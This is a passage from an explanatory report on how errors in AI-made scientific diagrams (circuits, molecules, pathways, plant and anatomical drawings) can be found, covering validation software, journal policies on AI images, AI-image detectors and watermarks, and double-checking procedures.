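When a diagram is written as code, someone with a reliable list of claims to compare it with can find a false line quickly. Graphviz doesn't check whether a relation is true, so if a language model wrongly writes that SOCS activates JAK, the picture can still look perfect. Writing code also doesn't make a model choose the right content. In *SciFlow-Bench*, diagrams that GPT-4o wrote in Graphviz scored slightly lower than the best image model's drawings.

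The layout can also mislead readers even when the code is correct. If the code connects A to C but the arrow passes behind box B, a reader may see A leading to B and B leading to C. *SciFig* still produces some overlaps and unclear arrow routes after four rounds of corrections. A version of AutoIllustrate that used OpenAI's Codex instead of Claude was about as faithful but much less readable (34.4 compared with 47.8), because it tended to produce cluttered diagrams. A script can check the relations in the code, but someone still has to look at the picture to catch these layout problems.

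Writing the diagram as code helps less with anatomy. A program can draw a realistic heart, but its code is mostly a long list of coordinates, and nobody can tell from the numbers whether the aorta leaves the left ventricle. Code therefore loses its main advantage, that the relations between parts are easy to list. The labels can still be editable text on top of a picture, so a script can check their spelling and confirm that none is missing, but an anatomist has to check that each pointer ends on the right structure. None of the studies of method figures tests anatomical diagrams, and *SciFig* lists them, along with chemical structures, among the types its benchmark doesn't cover.

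Restyling a correct diagram with an image model can introduce errors. Lange and colleagues report that AutoIllustrate's image model tends to turn one-way arrows into two-way ones. In one of their own figures, an arrow labelled "No weight transport" gained a second head that wasn't in the draw.io version. The same change to an arrow for "JAK phosphorylates STAT" would wrongly show STAT phosphorylating JAK as well, and a script that read only the original code would miss it. An author can avoid this risk by publishing the plain version. If the restyled version goes to the journal, someone has to check each arrow against the original.

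## Which errors can circuit, chemistry and pathway tools find?

Some disciplines have software that can test a design once someone writes it in a formal notation. A circuit simulator can calculate the voltages in an amplifier, and a chemistry program can reject a carbon atom with five bonds. These tools are good at finding designs that can't exist or can't work. To find a design that is possible but wrong, they also need a statement of what the author intended. None works directly on a pixel image, so a person or an AI model first has to convert the picture into the notation, and that conversion is often the weakest step.

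### Three faults in a voltage divider

An engineer tests a circuit from its netlist, which lists the components and the points (nodes) that each one connects. A voltage divider, which uses two resistors to lower a voltage, takes three lines:

```
V1  in   0    5
R1  in   out  1k
R2  out  0    4k
```

The first line puts a 5-volt supply between the node `in` and ground, which netlists call `0`. The other lines put R1 between `in` and `out`, and R2 between `out` and ground. The resistors have 1,000 and 4,000 ohms, so the output is

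$$V_{out} = 5 \times \frac{R_2}{R_1 + R_2} = 5 \times \frac{4}{1 + 4} = 4 \text{ volts}$$

A program can check this circuit in three ways. An electrical rule check looks for things that would be wrong in almost any circuit, such as an unconnected terminal or a short circuit. A simulator, usually a version of the program SPICE, calculates the voltages. A wiring comparison tests whether the netlist has the same connections as the one the author intended. It often ignores names and values.

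| Drawing | Rule check | Simulated output | Wiring comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | Passes | 4 V | Matches |
| "Out" label on the wrong side of R1 | Passes | 5 V | Matches |
| R1 and R2 swapped | Passes | 1 V | Matches |
| Lower end of R2 unconnected | Fails | 5 V | Doesn't match |

When the "out" label is in the wrong place, every terminal still connects to something, so the rule check finds no error. The wiring comparison also passes, because the parts still form the same loop and only a name has moved. The simulation gives 5 volts, which is wrong, but to detect the error, someone has to supply the expected value, for example from the text of the paper.

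A simulation only tests the quantities that someone compares, so a drawing can give the right voltage and still be wrong. Resistors of 10 and 40 ohms would also give 4 volts, but 100 times as much current would flow through them.

In *Validation and Simulation Catch Different Errors*, Hedayati Pirouzan (2026) ran a voltage divider with an unconnected resistor in ngspice, a free version of SPICE. With two equal resistors, the simulator returned 5.00 volts instead of 2.50, with no error or warning. The same study had GPT-4o-mini, an older model, design 150 circuits with some automatic repair. Of these, 117 passed the rule check and ran in the simulator, while ten failed both. Another 16 failed the rule check but ran without an error. In 12 of those 16, the model had included every requested component but left a terminal unconnected.

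The remaining seven circuits passed the rule check but didn't run. The check usually missed the fault because it only counted how many terminals met at each node. It therefore accepted a node between two capacitors, where no direct current can flow and the simulator can't find a voltage. A stronger model produced no circuits that failed the check but ran, so the 16 that did are a poor guide to how often current models make that mistake.

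A wiring comparison can find faults that don't show in the labels or general appearance. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a benchmark for AI-designed chip layouts, two models laid out the same comparator. Both layouts were compact and passed the design rule check, which covers physical limits such as the spacing between wires. But in the layout from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, two transistor gates each connected to the node on their own side instead of the node on the opposite side. All 12 external connections had the right names, so the fault appeared only when software compared the internal wiring with the intended netlist.

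Whole circuit boards are harder to test. *pcbGPT* (2026), which describes a system that designs them, points out that straightforward simulation can't validate many circuits with embedded processors. Where simulation is possible, it can show how a circuit behaves over time, which fixed rules can't. For this reason, *HWE-Bench* (2026), a test of AI-designed boards, runs a simulation after the rule check.

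Rule checks can also miss connections that are allowed but wrong. *TypedSchematics* (2025) notes that they don't cover communication protocols, so they can't verify the links between blocks of a circuit. *DRCY* (Dumont, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a microcontroller's reset pin. A rule check can confirm that the pin connects to something, but not that it connects to the reset circuit in the manufacturer's datasheet. In the system the paper describes, AI agents fetch the datasheets and compare the design with them pin by pin. This is the right kind of check, but the company that sells the system wrote the paper, which doesn't report how many errors the system finds or misses.

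### Reading a circuit from a picture

All of these checks start from a netlist, which AI models often get wrong when they recover it from a picture. Li and Ding (2026), in *SGAnalog*, gave seven models 66 schematics of open-source chip designs. They exported each picture and its correct netlist from the same file to avoid human transcription errors.

| Model | Schematics with exactly the right wiring |
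| --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 14% |

Tracing the wires was the hard part. When a model got the wiring right, it also read the transistor sizes almost perfectly. Labels seem to help with tracing, because Opus 5's score fell from 52% to 36% when Li and Ding removed the names designers had given to wires and parts. GPT-5.6 Sol's wrong netlists were often close to correct, while Opus 5's tended to have severe errors, which matters if a person will repair the netlist.

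Models often misread crossing wires. In many schematics, two wires that cross are connected only if there is a dot at the crossing, and a model that misses this convention merges two separate nodes. *VLM-CAD* (2026) reports such mistakes in a test on 122 visually noisy schematics. A model can also recognise a type of circuit, such as an amplifier, without tracing its wiring. In the test, Gemini 3 Flash named the circuit type correctly 96% of the time, compared with 69% for Image2Net, a dedicated schematic-reading tool, but Image2Net was better at identifying the connections.

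*SINA* (Aldowaish, Karumanchi and colleagues, 2026) describes another dedicated tool. On 40 schematics, its netlists had the right wiring in 37 cases and the right simulated behaviour in 36. One netlist had the right wiring but two swapped resistors, the same fault as in the third row of the divider table. The simulator ran 39 of the 40 netlists without errors, including three with the wrong output.

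Aldowaish and colleagues' tool got 90% to 92.5% of circuits right. The paper's headline accuracy of 96.67% is the product of three average scores, for text, components and structure. The test pictures were fairly easy, because the researchers left out schematics with crossing wires to compare their tool with one that couldn't handle them. In a separate test, their tool found 87% of crossings.

As with other read-back checks, a mismatch may come from an error in the reading, not the drawing. If Fable 5 reads a correct schematic as well as it read those 66, the netlist has a 44% chance of failing the comparison. A match is much stronger evidence, because a faulty drawing could match only if the model's misreading undid the fault, or if the model reported a familiar circuit's standard wiring instead of what was drawn.

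### Molecules

Chemists can write a molecule as a line of text in a notation called SMILES. Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, is `CCO`, for two carbon atoms and an oxygen atom in a chain. SMILES usually leaves out the hydrogen atoms, and software adds them. The same molecule can have several SMILES strings (`OCC` is also ethanol), so a program converts the strings to a standard form before comparing them. It can also compare InChIKeys, short codes based on another notation, InChI.

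The first check is valence, the number of bonds an atom can form. Carbon normally forms four, so a program such as RDKit, a free chemistry toolkit, rejects `CC(C)(C)(C)C`, in which the second carbon has five. This check misses a wrong molecule if every atom has the right number of bonds. For example, an image model asked for ethanol might put the oxygen between the two carbons, which gives dimethyl ether (`COC`), a different compound with the same atoms. The program can catch this error only by comparing the drawing with ethanol.

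A valence check finds surplus bonds far more easily than missing ones. If a drawing shows a single bond where there should be a double one, the software adds hydrogen atoms to complete the valences and accepts the molecule.

Mistakes by picture-reading tools give some idea of how little a validity check catches. Andonian, Rodriques and colleagues (2026), in *MarkushGlyph and OCSRGlyph*, examined 344 molecules from US patents that their tool, OCSRGlyph, had misread:

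- 196 had the wrong connections between atoms.
- 136 had the right connections but the wrong arrangement in space.
- 12 were not valid SMILES.

A validity check would have missed about 97% of these errors. Image models may make cruder mistakes than a dedicated reader, so the check could miss a smaller share of the errors in AI-made drawings. Comparing a drawing with the intended compound could also miss the 136 errors of arrangement if the program compares only connections. Two molecules can have the same connections but be mirror images with different properties, and such a program would treat them as identical.

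How well the comparison works depends mostly on the type of picture. In *Real Data Closes Synthetic-to-Real Gap in Optical Chemical Structure Recognition*, Guan, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on computer-drawn molecules. It read 95% of clean computer-drawn images correctly but only 15% of figures from chemistry journals. For the journal figures, 72% of its answers were valid molecules, so about two thirds of its wrong answers would have passed a validity check. Adding real figures to the training data helped a lot, and the team's best model read 49% of the journal figures correctly.

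*MolRecBench-Wild* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects 5,029 structures from 820 recent chemistry papers and deliberately includes many difficult ones. Some can't be written fully in SMILES because chemists used unusual bond types or drew a group of atoms as a coloured shape. One tool read "Ph", the abbreviation for a phenyl group, as "Pb", the symbol for lead.

| Pictures | Reader | Read exactly right |
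| --- | --- | --- |
| US patents | OCSRGlyph | 94% |
| Journal figures used by Guan and colleagues | Their best model | 49% |
| Recent papers in MolRecBench-Wild | MolScribe, a dedicated tool | 41% |
| Recent papers in MolRecBench-Wild | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% |
| Recent papers in MolRecBench-Wild | GPT-5 | 20% |

General models newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 may well do better. Clean drawings from an image model might also be easier to read than journal figures, but none of these studies tested that.

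If errors are independent, a success rate of 94% per molecule would give a success rate of about 73% for a reaction scheme with five molecules. At 49% per molecule, the rate for the scheme would be about 3%, so nearly every correct scheme would fail the comparison.

Many chemical drawings also show a family of compounds, with labels such as "R1" for the parts that vary. Andonian and colleagues' tool for these drawings got between 52% and 61% of them exactly right on three test sets, and GPT-5.6 Sol got between 15% and 41%.

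A round trip is one way to look for reading errors. In *ChemExplain* (2026), one tool converts a picture to SMILES, RDKit redraws the molecule, a second tool reads the new drawing, and a program compares the two results. This can expose a reading that changes after redrawing, but it misses a wrong reading that is still a valid molecule. If the first tool reads ethanol as dimethyl ether, RDKit will draw dimethyl ether, the second tool will probably read it correctly, and the two results will agree. A chemist who compares the redrawn molecule with the original picture would catch this error.

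### Biological pathways

Pathway diagrams have no equivalent of a valence check, because no simple law of nature rules out SOCS activating JAK. A program has to compare the diagram with what biologists have recorded in databases such as Reactome, WikiPathways and KEGG. The lookup itself is easy. *BioMaze* (2025), for example, describes a searchable version of KEGG in which each entry lists two items and the type of relation between them.

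Suppose a program extracts "SOCS activates JAK" from a figure. If the database lists SOCS as an inhibitor of JAK, the two conflict and a biologist should look at the arrow. If the database lists no relation between the two proteins, the program can't tell whether the arrow is right.

Databases cover only part of the literature, so missing entries are common. Hanspers, Riutta and colleagues (2020), in *Pathway information extracted from 25 years of pathway figures*, used software to collect the human gene names in 64,643 published figures. Of the 13,464 different genes they found, 28% were in neither WikiPathways nor Reactome. The software may have misread some names, but the gap is too large to assume a diagram is wrong because it shows a gene the databases lack. Relations are probably missing even more often, since a database can include two proteins without the link between them.

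New discoveries are the most likely to be missing from databases. The collection included 31 figures of the Hippo pathway, which controls organ size, made before the pathway first entered a database in 2012. A program that treated missing entries as errors would have rejected all 31.

Databases also differ. *Algorithmic Annotation of Functional Roles for Components of 3,044 Human Molecular Pathways* counts 6,105 genes in Reactome and 5,593 in KEGG, but 9,022 across six databases, so searching several will reduce the number of missing entries. The databases may also disagree, and a conflict with one of them doesn't prove that a figure is wrong either. For instance, KEGG describes the pairing of STAT proteins differently from Bidgood and colleagues, and a figure could reasonably follow either description.

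Pathway Figure OCR, the software that Hanspers and colleagues used, finds pathway figures in PubMed Central, reads their text and matches it against a list of gene names. According to *WikiPathways 2024*, the collection has since grown to more than 100,000 figures, and the software now also recognises chemicals and diseases. But it doesn't read the relations between the names, so it can't detect a reversed arrow.

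It isn't designed to find misspelled labels either. To recover as many genes as possible, it corrects common reading errors and unusual ways of writing names before looking for a match. A checker would also need to keep the original text, or it might correct a mistake without reporting it. The software can also identify genes that aren't there, as in one figure where it mistook amino acid abbreviations, such as "His" and "Met", for genes.

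There doesn't seem to be a recent test of how well AI models read relations in published pathway figures. *Knossos and Ariadne* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a test on 1,200 computer-generated diagrams of food webs, natural processes, circuits and other subjects. GPT-5.6 had an F1 of 97% for parts but 81% for relations, and the score for relations didn't depend on their type. At that rate, a model would misread one or two of the eight JAK-STAT relations before anyone compared them with a database. A small model that the team trained for this task reached 92%, but only 53% to 69% on diagrams from another source, evidently because much of what it had learned was specific to one style of drawing.

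Programs can also check a diagram against drawing rules. SBGN, the shared notation for biological diagrams, limits what each kind of line can join. In its most detailed version, an inhibition line has to end on a process, such as the phosphorylation of STAT, and not on a protein. A program can find a breach of this rule without any data about JAK or STAT. But a diagram in which SOCS stimulates the phosphorylation would pass the check, even though it is false. The check also doesn't work on the many journal figures that don't follow SBGN.

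### Process plants and mechanical parts

Piping and instrumentation diagrams show how the pipes, valves, pumps and instruments in a plant are connected. DEXPI is a standard format for storing these diagrams as data. *Rule-based autocorrection of Piping and Instrumentation Diagrams (P&IDs) on graphs* (2025) describes software that turns a DEXPI file into a network, with components as nodes and pipes and signals as arrows. The software looks for patterns that break engineering rules and shows the engineer a corrected version. A rule might require a valve after each pump to stop liquid from flowing backwards.

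Checking a diagram against rules can find a missing valve, but it can miss a pipe that goes to the wrong tank, because a diagram with that error can still follow every rule. The software also leaves out minor components to keep the network small, so it can't check those.

A DEXPI file records which parts each pipe joins, but a scanned diagram doesn't, and software may read a single pipe as several unconnected pieces. *Advanced Integration of Discrete Line Segments in Digitized P&ID* (2025) deals with rejoining these pieces so that a program can follow the pipe from one component to the next. If the software joins the wrong pieces, the rule check will test connections that the diagram doesn't show.

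Drawings of mechanical parts allow a simpler check, because the dimensions have to add up. If a shaft has three sections marked 20, 30 and 25 mm and a total length marked 80 mm, at least one number is wrong, because the sections add up to 75 mm. The check doesn't show which number to correct. It would also pass a drawing with the total marked 75 mm, even if the shaft was supposed to be 80 mm long.

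As with circuits, the program first needs each number matched to the correct line. *From Drawings to Decisions* (2025) describes a tool that converts engineering drawings into structured manufacturing data. General models are better at finding parts in such drawings than at explaining them. In *Enginuity* (2026), a benchmark based on US military service manuals, leading models located between 61% and 87% of the components. On 60 questions that required reasoning about the diagrams, they averaged 2.6 to 3.2 out of 5.

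### Anatomy

Anatomy has formal vocabularies too. One is the Foundational Model of Anatomy, an ontology, or structured list of the parts of the human body and the relations between them. Once someone has listed the labels and connections in a drawing of a heart, a program could use the ontology to find a misspelled name or an aorta that leaves from the right ventricle instead of the left. A name check would also have caught the label "dck" on the Midjourney rat.

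It wouldn't have caught the size of the organ, because a list of names and connections leaves out most of what an anatomical drawing shows, including shape, proportion and exact position. If the wall of the left ventricle is drawn as thin as the wall of the right one, the drawing is wrong, but every item on the list is still true. The same goes for a mirror-image heart, which has all the normal parts and connections. Chemists can record which of two mirror-image forms a molecule has, but a list of neighbouring structures doesn't show whether an organ is mirrored.

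An anatomist still has to judge shape and position in a drawing of the heart. Two correct drawings may show the heart from different angles or cut it open in different places, and healthy hearts vary in shape. Software that compared a drawing's outlines with those in a reference figure would therefore reject many good drawings, unless the comparison were loose enough to let through a misplaced vessel.

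## Do disclosure rules and AI-image detectors help?

An editor can learn from a disclosure, and sometimes from a detector, that AI drew a figure. That is useful when there isn't time to check every figure, but it doesn't show whether the figure is correct. Detectors also tend to miss figures made by image models whose output wasn't in the detectors' training data.

### What journals allow

Journals disagree about whether an author may publish an AI-made pathway diagram. Springer Nature's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* policy, as of February 2026, bars AI-generated images because the legal issues around them are "broadly unresolved". It exempts images that come from agencies under contract with the publisher, appear in papers about AI, or are made with tools built on scientific data that people can attribute and verify. The ban covers scientific diagrams but not flow charts or simple graphs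 without images. It would therefore cover a JAK-STAT diagram with a drawing of a cell, but probably not the same eight relations in plain boxes, even though a reversed arrow would be equally wrong in both.

Springer Nature's ban on AI images appears to stand, though an author could read the framework it published in August 2026, which sorts uses of AI by risk, as permission to publish an AI-made diagram. *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026) lists photorealistic deepfakes as the only prohibited kind of image and lets AI contribute new content if people verify it and disclose its use. But *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers*, which contains the same framework, still had "Generally no" as its answer on AI images in November 2026.

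The *Science* journals adopted a similar rule in November 2023. It bars AI-generated images "without explicit permission from the editors", and the main example of an exception is papers about AI, according to Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers*. *PNAS* also lets its editorial office permit such images, according to *PNAS AI Policy*, a summary by the commercial site Manusights.

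Other publishers allow AI-made diagrams if authors disclose them. PLOS requires authors to name the tool and explain how they used it and evaluated its output, as Dementia Researcher reports. The *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*) requires authors to disclose any use of "image creators" when they submit, according to Futurism's *Not Following the Rulers*. But it doesn't let them use generative AI to create or alter anything within "scientific or medical images", according to Manusights' *NEJM AI Policy*. It's unclear whether a schematic counts as a scientific image.

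Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals*, updated in June 2026, let authors use AI for explanatory images such as flow charts and schematics. Authors must name the tool and its version in the caption and also verify that the concepts are accurate. Frontiers has required both disclosure and checking since at least the time of the rat paper. According to a November 2024 TU Delft page based on its author guidelines, Frontiers allows AI-made visuals if authors disclose the tool, version and model.

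Of these publishers, Elsevier separates schematics from data images most clearly. It allows AI to help with plots only if they come directly from the data by a reproducible method, and it bars AI from creating or altering primary images such as micrographs and X-rays, even to adjust the brightness. In *Updated generative AI policies for journals*, Elsevier's Tyrone Zhang (2026) distinguishes conceptual diagrams from images that represent evidence. This is sensible because an invented micrograph is much harder to expose than a false arrow. The policy is less consistent about graphical abstracts. Authors may not use general-purpose image models for these, partly because of licensing, so they could publish an AI-made JAK-STAT diagram as a figure in the article but not as its graphical abstract.

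*AI-Generated Figures in Academic Publishing* (Davie Chen, 2026), a survey of 12 publishers' policies, makes the rules look more permissive than they are. It lists Springer Nature's restrictions as "partial" and describes *Science* as relying on general integrity standards for images, although both bar most AI-made images. It also promotes SciDraw, a commercial drawing platform, throughout. SciDraw's developers gave Chen access and generated the example figures, and the paper has no statement of competing interests. It isn't clear whether Chen has a financial stake in the company. The publishers' own pages are a better source for the rules.

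### How the rules worked in the known cases

Bans didn't keep AI-made figures out of *Scientific Reports* or *PNAS*, and each journal acted only after publishing the figure. *Scientific Reports*, a Springer Nature journal, published the autism infographic in November 2025. The University of Edinburgh's *Here's what the publishers exactly said about AI use*, from December 2025, quotes Springer Nature's ban in the same words as the 2026 version.

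The researchers who published the photograph with the misnumbered ruler in *NEJM* said they hadn't known the rules. One of them, Xiangdong Mu, told Retraction Watch that correcting the numbers with AI would have been "very easy", but that they had left the numbers alone to keep the data authentic. If they had corrected them, the PubPeer commenter would have lost the main clue that something was wrong.

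The rat paper is the best test of disclosure because it named Midjourney, as the rules required. Everyone involved could see that AI had drawn the figures, but nobody at the journal had to make sure that someone had checked them before publication.

Frontiers' screening software might not have filled this gap. According to the publisher's *Editorial policies and publication ethics*, as of November 2025, the software checks images for specific types of recycling, modification and manipulation. Midjourney drew the rat from scratch, so there may have been no recycled or altered image to find.

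A disclosure is more useful if it describes how the authors checked the figure, as PLOS requires. Elsevier's sample caption includes the sentence "All elements were reviewed for accuracy and completeness", but an author can copy that without checking the figure. Elsevier also recommends that authors keep evidence of their review, which editors can ask to see and compare with the figure.

Confidentiality rules also limit who can check a figure with software. Elsevier tells reviewers not to upload any part of a manuscript to an AI tool, so they can't give an unpublished diagram to a judge model. The publisher would have to run such checks itself. Springer Nature allows limited use of manuscript content in some secure tools.

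### How well detectors work

When authors don't disclose AI use, an editor might turn to a detector. Most detectors are neural networks trained on large sets of real and AI-made pictures. They score a picture on traces of the generation process, such as unusual relationships between neighbouring pixels or patterns in the fine texture, and label it AI-made if the score passes a threshold. They don't check whether the content is correct, so they can't catch a diagram that wrongly shows SOCS activating JAK.

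*SciFigDetect* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on 72,965 figures from open-access papers and 150,807 AI-made counterparts. AI agents read each paper and its original figure and wrote a detailed prompt, from which Nano Banana Pro or GPT-Image-1.5 drew a new version. Another agent scored each new figure for fidelity to the paper, appearance and logic, and the collection included those that averaged at least 0.6. Because only the average counted, a good-looking figure with weak logic could be included. The collection labels figures by origin, not by correctness.

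The detectors were CNNSpot, PatchFor, UniFD, LGrad, NPR, FreqNet, FatFormer, AIDE and Effort. Without training on scientific figures, they correctly identified 89% to 100% of the real figures as real but caught only 0.2% to 15% of the AI-made ones. Effort caught none of the AI-made illustrations or overview figures, the two categories closest to technical diagrams. The paper rates LGrad strongest, with an average accuracy of 53.68%, but that average gives real figures more weight than most of the other averages do. LGrad caught 8.5% of the AI-made figures.

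The test may have been slightly harder than real use. Hu and colleagues resized the AI-made figures and simplified the colours in diagrams so that detectors couldn't rely on irrelevant clues. These changes could also have erased some genuine traces of the image models.

Training on scientific figures helped a lot, but mainly with the image model that had supplied the examples. These are the results for Effort, the best detector after training on both:

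| AI-made figures in training | Real figures passed | GPT-Image-1.5 figures caught | Nano Banana Pro figures caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nano Banana Pro only | 99.7% | 28.4% | 97.6% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 only | 99.9% | 99.0% | 52.0% |
| Both | 98.3% | 95.8% | 92.6% |

NPR seemed to transfer better. After training on Nano Banana Pro alone, it caught 88% of the GPT figures, but it also flagged 34% of the real ones, which would be too many for a journal to accept. Journals will usually face the situation in the first two rows, because authors can switch to a new image model as soon as it comes out. The test didn't include GPT-Image-2, for example.

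Ordinary file conversion can also make detectors less accurate. Effort's average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 71.6% when Hu and colleagues saved the test pictures as JPEGs at quality 95, a light compression that few people would notice. With added noise, it fell to about 66.7%. A detector that labeled every picture AI-made would score almost the same, because real figures make up a third of the average and pictures from the two image models make up the rest. Hu and colleagues report only the average for this test, so Effort may have been flagging nearly every real figure, or it may have failed in some other way. CNNSpot lost less than two points from the light compression, but it was less accurate to begin with.

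### Watermarks and signed records

Software can look for a mark deliberately added when the image was generated, instead of guessing from traces. Google's SynthID changes a picture's pixels in ways that are too small to see but that a matching program can recognise. C2PA, a standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, attaches a record to the file that can name the tool and list the edits, along with a digital fingerprint of the picture. The software that made the picture signs the record with a cryptographic key. If someone later changes the picture or the record, the two no longer match.

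A C2PA record is easy to lose. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and many programs and websites discard it when they save a picture again. SynthID is harder to lose because it is in the picture itself and Google designed it to survive common changes such as cropping and compression. Heavy editing can still damage it, and tracing the diagram as an SVG file replaces the watermarked pixels with new shapes. A diagram that a language model writes in Graphviz has no pixel watermark, and people who run an open image model on their own computers can leave the watermark out.

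A valid mark is therefore good evidence that AI was involved, but a missing one proves very little. Even a valid mark may not show how much the AI did. An author who draws a correct pathway by hand and has an image model tidy the fonts could end up with the same watermark as one who generated the whole diagram from a one-sentence prompt.

### Origin and correctness

Even a perfect detector would flag a correct AI-made diagram and pass a false one drawn by a person. Detectors are useful for finding errors only if AI-made figures are wrong more often than others. If $q$ is the share of flagged figures that AI really drew, $a$ is the error rate of AI-made figures and $h$ is the error rate of human-made ones, then roughly

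$$\text{share of flagged figures that are wrong} = q\,a + (1-q)\,h$$

If $a$ and $h$ are equal, the detector is no better than picking figures at random, however accurate it is about origin. If $a$ is much higher, a flag can direct scarce checking time to the right place. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 figures, 100 of them AI-made, and 30% of the AI-made figures and 5% of the others are wrong. Nobody has measured these rates for submitted figures, so the numbers are only an illustration. There would be 75 wrong figures in total, and the editor's results would depend on how they chose which ones to check:

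| How the editor chooses | Figures to check | Wrong figures among them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every author discloses honestly | 100 | 30 |
| Effort, trained on both image models | 110 | 29 |
| AIDE, without training on scientific figures | 117 | 10 |
| At random | 110 | 8 |

A well-trained detector would more than triple the number of errors found for the same effort, but the AIDE detector would barely beat chance. Honest disclosure works at least as well as the best detector and needs no software. However, an editor who checked only AI-made figures would miss all 45 wrong figures drawn by people. The editor would also need to find someone who understands the flagged diagrams, because a flag doesn't show where the error is.

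There is a reasonable case for banning AI-made figures even though many of them are correct. To enforce a ban, an editor only has to determine whether AI made the figure, which requires no knowledge of immunology. Checking accuracy could mean going through dozens of labels and arrows. *PNAS* could object to the AI-made figure in its commentary without establishing whether anything in it was false.

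A ban hurts authors who would have used the tools well. Many researchers have neither the skill nor the money to produce good figures. Sebastian Porsdam Mann, an ethicist at the University of Copenhagen, told *Nature*, in the article that Dementia Researcher reprinted, that AI could make scientific illustration accessible to everyone. A ban also gives authors who use AI anyway a reason to hide it. Editors would then lose disclosure, which is their best clue about which figures to check first because detectors are so unreliable.

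## How should authors, reviewers and engineers check a diagram?

Authors should list everything a diagram must show before anyone draws it. A colleague who hasn't seen the list should then write down what the finished drawing shows, so the author can compare the two. For a figure as small as the JAK-STAT pathway, this takes roughly two hours, including the drawing. Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure on AI-made diagrams. Researchers have tried parts of it, and the rest comes from engineering offices, hospitals and journals, where double-checking is more popular than the evidence for it warrants.

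### The procedure for the JAK-STAT figure

| Step | Who does it | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write the claim list, with a source for each claim | Author | 30–40 minutes |
| Check the list against the sources | A co-author who knows the pathway | 15 minutes |
| Draw the figure from the list | Author, with an AI model | 15–30 minutes |
| Write down what the picture shows | A colleague who hasn't seen the list or the caption | 10–15 minutes |
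| Compare the two lists | Author | 5 minutes |
| Correct the figure | Author | 5–20 minutes |
| Read the figure again after every change | The same colleague or a new one | 5–15 minutes each time |

These times are estimates, based on about two minutes to find a source for each claim and at least half a minute to read the claim from the picture.

The full list has 20 claims. Eight are the relations, and eight are the labels the figure needs (cytokine, receptor, JAK, STAT, SOCS, membrane, nucleus and genes). The other four cover counts and positions: the dimer has two STATs, the cytokine is outside the cell, JAK is on the inner side of the membrane, and the genes are in the nucleus. KEGG can serve as the source for the main sequence, and the review by Bidgood and colleagues for the inhibition by SOCS.

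Writing the list forces the author to make decisions that a drawing can hide, such as whether to show STAT switching on the SOCS genes. The author should also note anything left out on purpose, such as the phosphatases, so nobody reports it as missing.

A co-author has to check the list because every later step relies on it. If the author wrongly believes that STAT phosphorylates JAK, the list, the drawing and the colleague's account will all contain that error, and comparing them won't reveal it.

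The colleague who reads the picture needs to know that a flat bar means inhibition, but doesn't need to know the pathway. An expert might even do worse at this step, by writing "SOCS inhibits JAK" out of habit when the line really ends in an arrowhead. For each line, the colleague should write down where it starts, what sign it ends in and where it ends, and should put "can't read" instead of guessing. Suppose the two lists differ in four places:

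| Claim list | Colleague's account | Correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SOCS inhibits JAK | An arrowhead points from SOCS to JAK | Replace the arrowhead with a flat bar |
| STAT docks on the receptor | No such line | Add the line |
| The dimer has two STATs | Three STATs are joined together | Remove one |
| No such claim | The cytokine activates STAT | Move the arrow from the cytokine, which runs past the receptor and stops near STAT |

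In the last row, the image model may have drawn the right relation unclearly. The author should still move the arrow, because other readers will probably misread it in the same way.

If the figure is a pixel image, a correction may change other parts of it, so the colleague has to check all 20 claims again. The same applies if the author restyles the figure or the journal redraws it for publication. Sun and colleagues similarly require a strict reviewer to list what is missing from the finished picture when an AI system edits a diagram. They found that these edits most often failed after a single judgment that the figure "looks done".

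### How much each check adds

Suppose a diagram makes $n$ claims, each with a probability $e$ of being wrong, and each of $k$ checkers independently finds a share $d$ of the errors. If the author corrects every error they find without adding new ones, then

$$P(\text{flawless}) = \left(1 - e\,(1-d)^k\right)^n$$

If a diagram makes 20 claims and each has a 5% chance of being wrong, 36% of such diagrams have no errors before any check. A checker who finds 70% of errors cuts the error rate per claim to 1.5%, which raises the share of diagrams with no errors to 74%. A second checker who finds 70% of the remaining errors cuts the rate to 0.45% and raises the share to 91%.

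| Claims in the diagram | No check | One checker | Two independent checkers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 (the JAK-STAT relations alone) | 66% | 89% | 96% |
| 20 | 36% | 74% | 91% |
| 67 (a dense biology figure) | 3% | 36% | 74% |

The second checker helps less if they tend to miss the same errors as the first. If both people miss exactly the same errors, the share for 20 claims stays at 74%. If the second finds only 35% of the errors the first missed, the share rises to 82%.

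Checkers may also find fewer than the assumed 70% of errors. The *BMJ*'s reviewers found about 30% of the major errors planted in manuscripts, though they had whole papers to read and no list to check them against. If checkers found 30% of the errors in a diagram, one checker would raise the share of flawless diagrams from 36% to only 49%, and two to 61%.

Restyling a diagram can undo much of this checking. If an image model redraws the 20-claim figure after two checks and makes 1% of the claims wrong, the share of flawless diagrams falls from 91% to 75%, which erases nearly all of the second check's benefit.

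Using different methods can make two checks more independent. If the author wrote the figure in Graphviz, a script can check the code while a colleague reads the picture, and the two checks will tend to miss different errors.

### Double-checking in hospitals

Researchers have studied whether a second check helps in hospitals, which often require two nurses to verify a high-risk drug before giving it to a patient. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) reviews 13 studies and finds too little evidence that double-checking reduces errors or harm. Only three of the studies were good quality. One found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and one reported only how often nurses followed the policy.

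*A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) tested pairs of nurses with a simulated patient. Seven of the 21 pairs assigned to double-check caught a planted dosing error, as did two of the 22 assigned to a single check. The second check probably helped, although the numbers are small, and two thirds of the pairs who used it still missed the error.

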